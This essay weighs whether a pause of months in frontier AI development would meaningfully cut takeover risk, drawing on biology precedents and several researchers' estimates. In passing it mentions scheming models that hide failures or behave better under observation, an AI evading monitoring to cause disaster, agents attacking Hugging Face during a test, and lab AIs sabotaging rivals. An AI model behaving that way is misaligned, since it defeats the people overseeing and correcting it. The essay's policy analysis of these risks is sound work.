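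### Why rivalry was weaker in biology

The biologists who stopped in 1974 risked losing credit for a discovery, which matters a great deal to scientists. The patent dispute and the talk of a "closed shop" show that they were competing. But nobody expected to lose a company, or to hand military power to a hostile country, by waiting seven months. An oil company that waits loses income, but the oil does not go to a competitor in the meantime. An AI company that waits loses some of the value of its lead every month that its rivals keep working.

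The timing of the recombinant DNA halt was also lucky. In July 1974 the technique was about a year old and not close to yielding a product. Two and a half years later, when several groups were racing to copy the insulin gene, one of the leading laboratories kept using forbidden material for a month after discovering that it wasn't allowed. If Berg had waited until 1977 to ask for a voluntary halt, the people whose cooperation he needed most might well have ignored him.

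This counts against pausing late. Bostrom wants the pause to come when the system exists and safety researchers can learn the most from it, but that is also when a company has the most to gain by breaking its promise. A developer can reduce the problem by committing early, while the sacrifice is still distant, and by giving someone else the power to enforce the commitment. The Berg letter needed neither, so it offers little evidence of how a voluntary pause would go among trillion-dollar companies.

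### Hazards that stay still

A virus in a freezer does not become more dangerous over a few months, so the scientists who paused their research in 1974 and 2012 could hold meetings for months without the problem changing much. A single AI model is similar in that its weights do not change in storage. But researchers have to run the model to study it, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. A scheming model might also behave better when it is being observed, unlike bacteria.

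At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks that AI models can complete would grow about fourfold in the 216 days between the Berg letter and the end of the Asilomar meeting, and more than 80-fold in the 23 months between the letter and the NIH guidelines. A pause that covered every developer would prevent most of this growth, but one that covered a single company would not. Even in the 1970s, when the science moved far more slowly, the guidelines were out of date within six months. Rules for AI at the threshold would need a quick revision procedure from the first day, which is what Fredrickson most regretted leaving out.

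The idea of matching containment to risk carries over best. Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy modelled its safety levels on those for biology laboratories. This approach lets most work continue and gives developers a reason to improve their safeguards, because better containment allows them to do more. The Asilomar scientists could also hope for bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, so that one careless person could not cause a disaster. AI developers have no safeguard that dependable, because a stolen model works just as well on the thief's computers and its owner cannot count on it to stop working.

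## Whether months are enough

Most people who want to slow AI down would prefer a pause of a few months to no pause. They disagree about how much danger would remain afterward, and so about whether a short pause is worth their effort.

### A year or two, or many years

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for alignment. In his November essay, he adds that nobody can bring the risks to zero but that "with the right choices, we can make them very small." He objects to thinking of AI as a throw of the dice, because he thinks the odds depend on how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can look inside the model, and whether it is willing to hold the model back.

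Mowshowitz fairly complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Even if the risk depends on people's choices, the right choice might be to wait ten years.

Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, thinks it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the group expects that such a long slowdown would probably require an international agreement. Even taking into account the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI, which the group calls "nebulous", it does not think anyone is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence.

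Part of this disagreement is about how low the risk needs to be. Suppose the chance of takeover starts at 40% and each year of safety work halves it. Two years would bring it down to 10%, but getting to 1% would take more than five. Amodei could be right that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk and still be wrong to imply that it can make the risk very small.

In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says a few months are probably not enough to solve alignment and that it will probably take more than a year. If only humans did the research, he would not expect even a decade to be enough. He finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could solve it in a few years.

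The Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes the longest halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to stop progress toward superintelligence for as long as it takes to solve alignment, potentially decades. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Since nobody knows how hard alignment is, they would prepare for a long halt and let world leaders end it early if alignment turned out to be easy.

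Greenblatt and Larsen are nearly as pessimistic, yet they wrote the most detailed plan for a pause of months. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, an online summary of their work, quotes them as saying that the plan uses limited resources effectively but "doesn't ensure a high degree of safety". A company following the plan would sometimes go ahead despite substantial risk, and without much confidence in its estimate of that risk.

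The plan is meant for a world in which only the leading company cares, so it does not contradict the ten-year delay in *AI 2040*. People who reject the plan as inadequate need to explain what that company should do instead.

### What the risk estimates imply about months

Greenblatt estimates a 7% chance of AI takeover under plan A, which includes ten years of safety work, and a 75% chance under plan E, which includes hardly any. On these estimates, a decade of safety work lowers the risk by 68 percentage points. How much of that reduction comes from the first few months depends on how quickly safety research reaches diminishing returns.

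The table below keeps Greenblatt's two figures at the ends and fills in the middle in two ways. In the first column of results, the risk falls by the same fraction every year, about 21%. In the other, progress is fast at first and then slows, so that after t months

risk = 75% × (1 + t)^(−0.49).

| Time for safety work | Steady progress | Fast progress at first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
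| 6 months | 67% | 29% |
| 2 years | 47% | 15% |
| 10 years | 7% | 7% |

The first six months of delay reduce the risk by 8 points if progress is steady and by 46 if it is fast at first. The next year and a half reduces it by another 20 points in the steady case and 14 in the fast one. Two people who agree on the risk with no delay and with a ten-year delay could therefore disagree about whether a six-month pause provides most of the benefit of the ten-year delay or about an eighth of it.

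Greenblatt and Larsen call a takeover "arguably the most likely outcome" of their plan for a pause lasting months, which suggests a risk of around 50%. If that figure is right, going from no effort to a pause of about six months lowers the risk by 25 percentage points, and extending the pause to ten years lowers it by another 43. Each of the first six months lowers the risk by about 4 points, compared with less than half a point for each later month, but most of the risk that time can remove remains after those six months.

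These figures overstate the effect of time alone. A world in which governments cooperate for ten years would also have more careful developers and less of a race, so some of the 68 points come from those differences. Kokotajlo is also less hopeful about the long plan than Greenblatt is. He cites a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even under plan A, although not every catastrophe would be a takeover.

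### What a long halt would require

Most of the ten-year delay in *AI 2040* comes from slowing AI development rather than pausing it. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States and China would forbid rapid self-improvement by AI and make companies publish their training methods, so that safety researchers everywhere could learn from them and governments could spot violations. Companies in several countries would reach roughly the same level. Development would stop in the mid-2030s, when AI matched the best human experts, and would not resume until alignment was solved.

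Kokotajlo worries that if such a deal collapsed, countries might resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, because chips would have piled up in the meantime. The plan would therefore make the new data centers easy to destroy. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's data centers, or each could build its data centers abroad, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war.

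A short pause largely avoids the problem of computing power building up while development is paused. In ronbodkin's model, a company's computing power grows 2.8-fold each year, so it increases tenfold in a little over two years but less than doubles in six months.

Scher and colleagues would stop development earlier, before AI can automate AI research. Their proposed agreement would ban any training run that takes more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek's R1 model, from early 2025, took about four times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Anyone with more than 16 leading AI chips, worth about half a million dollars in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models.

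The agreement also bans research into better training methods, which its designers regret but consider necessary. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after a little more than four years, a run at the lower limit would produce a model as capable as a run at the upper limit did at the start. Over six months, training would become only 1.7 times more efficient. Governments therefore need to police this research during a halt of decades, but not during one of months.

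The restrictions have no end date. Conditions for lifting them might include a research field that has been solving alignment problems for years, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse.

Scher and colleagues also argue against waiting for the threshold. They say nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new models. This is a strong objection to Bostrom's late pause, but an earlier halt gives up the faster learning he expects from the finished system.

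Some supporters of a long halt want to use it to make people more intelligent before trying to align AI. Carlsmith describes a proposal of this kind by Yudkowsky and Soares, in which the enhanced people would solve the alignment problem. If this relies on changing biological brains, Carlsmith expects it to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop the method and create the enhanced people, who would then have to do the research at the speed of human thought. A pause of a few months would be of very little use to anyone who thinks this is the only solution.

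### Whether the research has to happen in sequence

Kokotajlo's main argument against short pauses is that delays add up. He expects the way AI systems work to change several times before superintelligence, with many training runs in between. Developers will probably have to stop and reassess more than once, and perhaps restart some runs with a different design.

Suppose six generations of models separate the threshold from superintelligence, and each needs a month of safety work. If two of them also have to be retrained from scratch, at four months each, the total delay is 6 + 2 × 4 = 14 months. If each generation needs only two weeks and none has to be retrained, the total is about three months. Extra researchers would help with the work on each generation, but they could not study one before the previous one had been built.

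Kokotajlo also thinks it is probably impossible to align a superintelligence while going at maximum speed, because safety measures take time. For instance, a training run might take longer if part of its computing power went to safety.

He was asked why companies could not just fix problems as they appeared, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. He answered that a scheming model can hide its failures until it is too late. Developers learn quickly from failures they can see, but a month without visible failures may mean either that nothing is wrong or that they have missed something.

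Amdahl's law makes such a sequence hard to fit into months, even with very fast AI researchers. Suppose alignment would take ten years at human speed, an estimate Kokotajlo considers too low. If a fraction h of this work cannot be sped up, that part alone takes 10h years. To finish in six months, h would have to be below 5%, and to finish in three months, below 2.5%. In Anthropic's jailbreak project, the work of outside testers alone took about two-thirds of the time, far more than 5%, though one project is weak evidence.

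The usual reply is that the pause only has to prepare the handoff to AI systems, which would then handle most of the sequence by dealing with each new generation themselves. This makes a plan of months far more realistic, but only if those systems can do it.

### Whether aligned AI can align its successor

Scher and colleagues doubt that months are enough for AI to solve the alignment problem. Roughly human-level AI may be too weak to solve it quickly, and building more capable AI to help would bring back the danger that the research is meant to prevent. The early systems would also have to be aligned, or at least controllable enough to do useful work. Scher and colleagues think each is unlikely on its face, and that it would be hard to have well-founded confidence in either. Still, they admit that automating alignment research might work if companies were much more careful than they are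 today.

At 50 times human speed, each copy of an AI system would get through about four years of thinking in a one-month reserve. But if capability research speeds up just as much, the next generation also arrives sooner, and the systems have no more time to think per generation than before. They gain only if safety work speeds up more than capability work. That could happen if capability research depends more on scarce computing power, or if the systems choose to go slowly.

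A small weakness at the start can also grow. Suppose again that six generations remain and that the first system has a 5% chance of failing to align its successor.

| Chance of failure with each new generation | Chance that all six succeed |
|---|---|
| Grows by half | 30% |
| Stays at 5% | 74% |
| Halves | 90% |

Every row has the same starting system, but the results differ because Redwood Research's "basin" exists in the last row, where each generation is better at the task than the one before, and not in the first. A pause of a few months can improve the starting system, but it gives researchers little chance to observe several successive generations and see whether failures are increasing or decreasing. They could try this earlier with weaker models, although the trend might not continue in more capable ones.

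Even if the leading company succeeds at alignment, less careful rivals would still be a few months behind. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* lists four ways the leader's AI systems might deal with them. The systems could give away their alignment methods, which works only if the methods require few enough resources that a racing company will use them. They could also stay ahead of all rivals, get governments to restrain the rivals, or sabotage them. Sabotage includes hacking rival projects and, at the extreme, the leading company taking over the world.

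A plan that relies on a pause of months can avoid a takeover by misaligned AI and still end with a single company in charge of everything. An agreement that slowed every developer would remove most of the pressure toward that outcome. But it could also concentrate power in whoever enforced it, which is one of Carlsmith's main worries about restraint between countries.

### The argument that even months are too many

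Other critics think alignment can be managed as part of ordinary work. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years. Decker compares the most likely danger to a cancer, in that an AI system would evade monitoring by other systems long enough to cause a disaster, for example with biological weapons or by convincing governments that they were under nuclear attack. Companies can lower this risk by spending more on monitoring, or by delaying when a particular situation looks risky.

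These precautions cost money, so a company needs a lead and some market power to afford them. Decker argues that if the leading companies paused now, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, which states that its views are independent.

Decker's argument is mainly against pausing early. A company that delays whenever something looks risky is already doing part of what a safety buffer requires, and Bostrom recommends saving the lead for those moments. The claim about three years is harder to accept. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, about two years after Decker wrote, and it is hard to be sure what will happen in the year after that.

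A pause would lead to deaths that superintelligence could have prevented, but their number is easy to overstate. About 31 million people, or 0.4% of the world's population, die in six months. A six-month pause would lead to that many extra deaths only if superintelligence would have prevented all of them, starting on its first day. Even then, if a takeover would kill everyone, the pause would save more lives than it lost as long as it lowered the chance of takeover by more than 0.4 percentage points. The smallest reduction for six months in the table based on Greenblatt's estimates is 8 points.

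The argument that a pause of several months would do more harm than good works only if the starting risk of AI takeover is very low. If that risk is 0.8% and a six-month pause halves it, the pause's harms and benefits are about equal. People who put the risk at 5% or more can't use this argument unless they think a pause would barely reduce it.

Carlsmith made a similar calculation that included the danger of something else destroying civilization during the delay. On these assumptions, each year of delay must lower the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points to be worthwhile. Carlsmith thinks this is quite easy to achieve for years, though maybe not for decades. In a well-coordinated world, the best delay would probably last at least a few years and potentially much longer.

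Carlsmith also thinks some supporters of restraint ask for too much. They want a pause even if the risk is 1% or lower, or refuse to end one without something like a formal proof of safety. Other dangers continue during a pause, so the decision to resume should depend on what another month would achieve.

### Whether a planned pause is an excuse to race

In autumn 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten started an argument about a strategy called SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Its supporters want companies to stop now, whatever their rivals do, and worried employees to resign and warn the public. Alexander opposed this. In a later reply, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he said his first choice was a pause by everyone, including governments, and his second was a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment.

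If neither works, Alexander wants to keep plan C available, in which the careful companies race to build a lead and then spend nearly all of it on safety.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that racing now with a plan to pause later is functionally the same as an ordinary race. He argues that Alexander and the people who openly want to dominate the technology all believe that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the good guys, and so conclude that they should speed up. Buterin is right about the period before the threshold. During that period, a company that intends to pause behaves just like one that does not, and its speed may leave everyone less time before the threshold arrives. Outsiders could tell the two apart only if the company had made commitments it could not break without harming itself.

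Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. But he finds the practical differences smaller than they look, since Alexander still supports a global pause. Häggström goes further and argues that a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay this. He estimates that Anthropic's 14-day wait would gain at most 84 days over six generations of models. The 84-day figure assumes research stops completely during each wait, and Gould and Bostock's model gives only 37 days.

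Greenblatt and Larsen have doubts about plan C themselves. They find it quite plausible that people will one day see letting rivals overtake as the obviously moral choice, but they don't expect any chief executive to make it.

### Whether a short pause leads to a longer one

Asking for a pause of months could also displace calls for a pause of years. Leahy and Gabe criticize people who privately think stopping AI would be best but decide it is infeasible, and so ask for something milder to be taken seriously. If enough experts do this, politicians never find out how many experts want a full stop, and it remains infeasible.

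A short pause might also make a longer one less likely. Politicians could treat the matter as settled, or the next pause could be harder to justify if nothing alarming turned up during the first. Carlsmith adds that a badly judged pause can cause a backlash and divide people without making anyone safer.

However, several plans for long delays begin with a short pause. The AI Futures Project's preferred plan is to stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that fails because China is determined to race, Lifland would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down. In August, the project recommended making domestic US limits international if possible, and the earlier the better. The project's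 pause would differ from a safety buffer mainly in how people used the time, because the most urgent work would be diplomatic.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes something similar for a single company. The company would announce that it had stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments. It would move the staff to alignment and products. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, then work with other companies and countries on a shared definition. If nobody joined, it would resume training.

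Irving argues that getting companies to promise to pause if the others do is no easier than getting one to pause first, because such a promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do. A real pause is a clearer signal, but the first company to pause loses part of its lead. After a few weeks of silence from its rivals, its managers would also have to decide whether any of them was still thinking about joining.

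Carlsmith favors something like a scaling policy, in which developers have to meet conditions at each new level of capability and have a realistic way of meeting them. He rejects the idea of a single pause in which researchers make a great deal of progress and the race then resumes as before. Under a scaling policy, the total delay is the sum of many short ones, and nobody has to choose its length in advance. Carlsmith also thinks even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference, and in a stag hunt it can make a rival more willing to cooperate.

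The precedents in biology and oil drilling mostly support this, because further restrictions followed each pause. None of the pauses used up people's willingness to be careful. But the agencies that wrote the later rules had powers that no American agency had over AI training in 2026.

Greenblatt's figures give a rough idea of how bad the crowding out would have to be. Suppose the worst case, in which a six-month pause makes a ten-year agreement impossible. The pause still lowers the overall risk if

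points gained from the pause > 68 × chance of the agreement without it.

If a pause would end any chance of an agreement but reduce the risk from 75% to 50%, it is worth having unless the chance of an agreement was above 37%. *AI 2040* puts the chance of something like its plan at only 5–20%. If the pause reduces the risk only to 67%, as in the case of steady progress, the cut-off falls to 12%, which is inside that range. In that case, if the pause halved the chance of an agreement instead of ending it, the cut-off would be 21%.

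How much a person should worry about crowding out therefore depends mostly on how much they expect the months to achieve. Someone who thinks a buffer would achieve a lot can accept it even if it somewhat lowers the chance of a treaty, but anyone who expects little from it, as Scher and colleagues do, has good reason to support a short pause only when it comes with a serious attempt to extend it.
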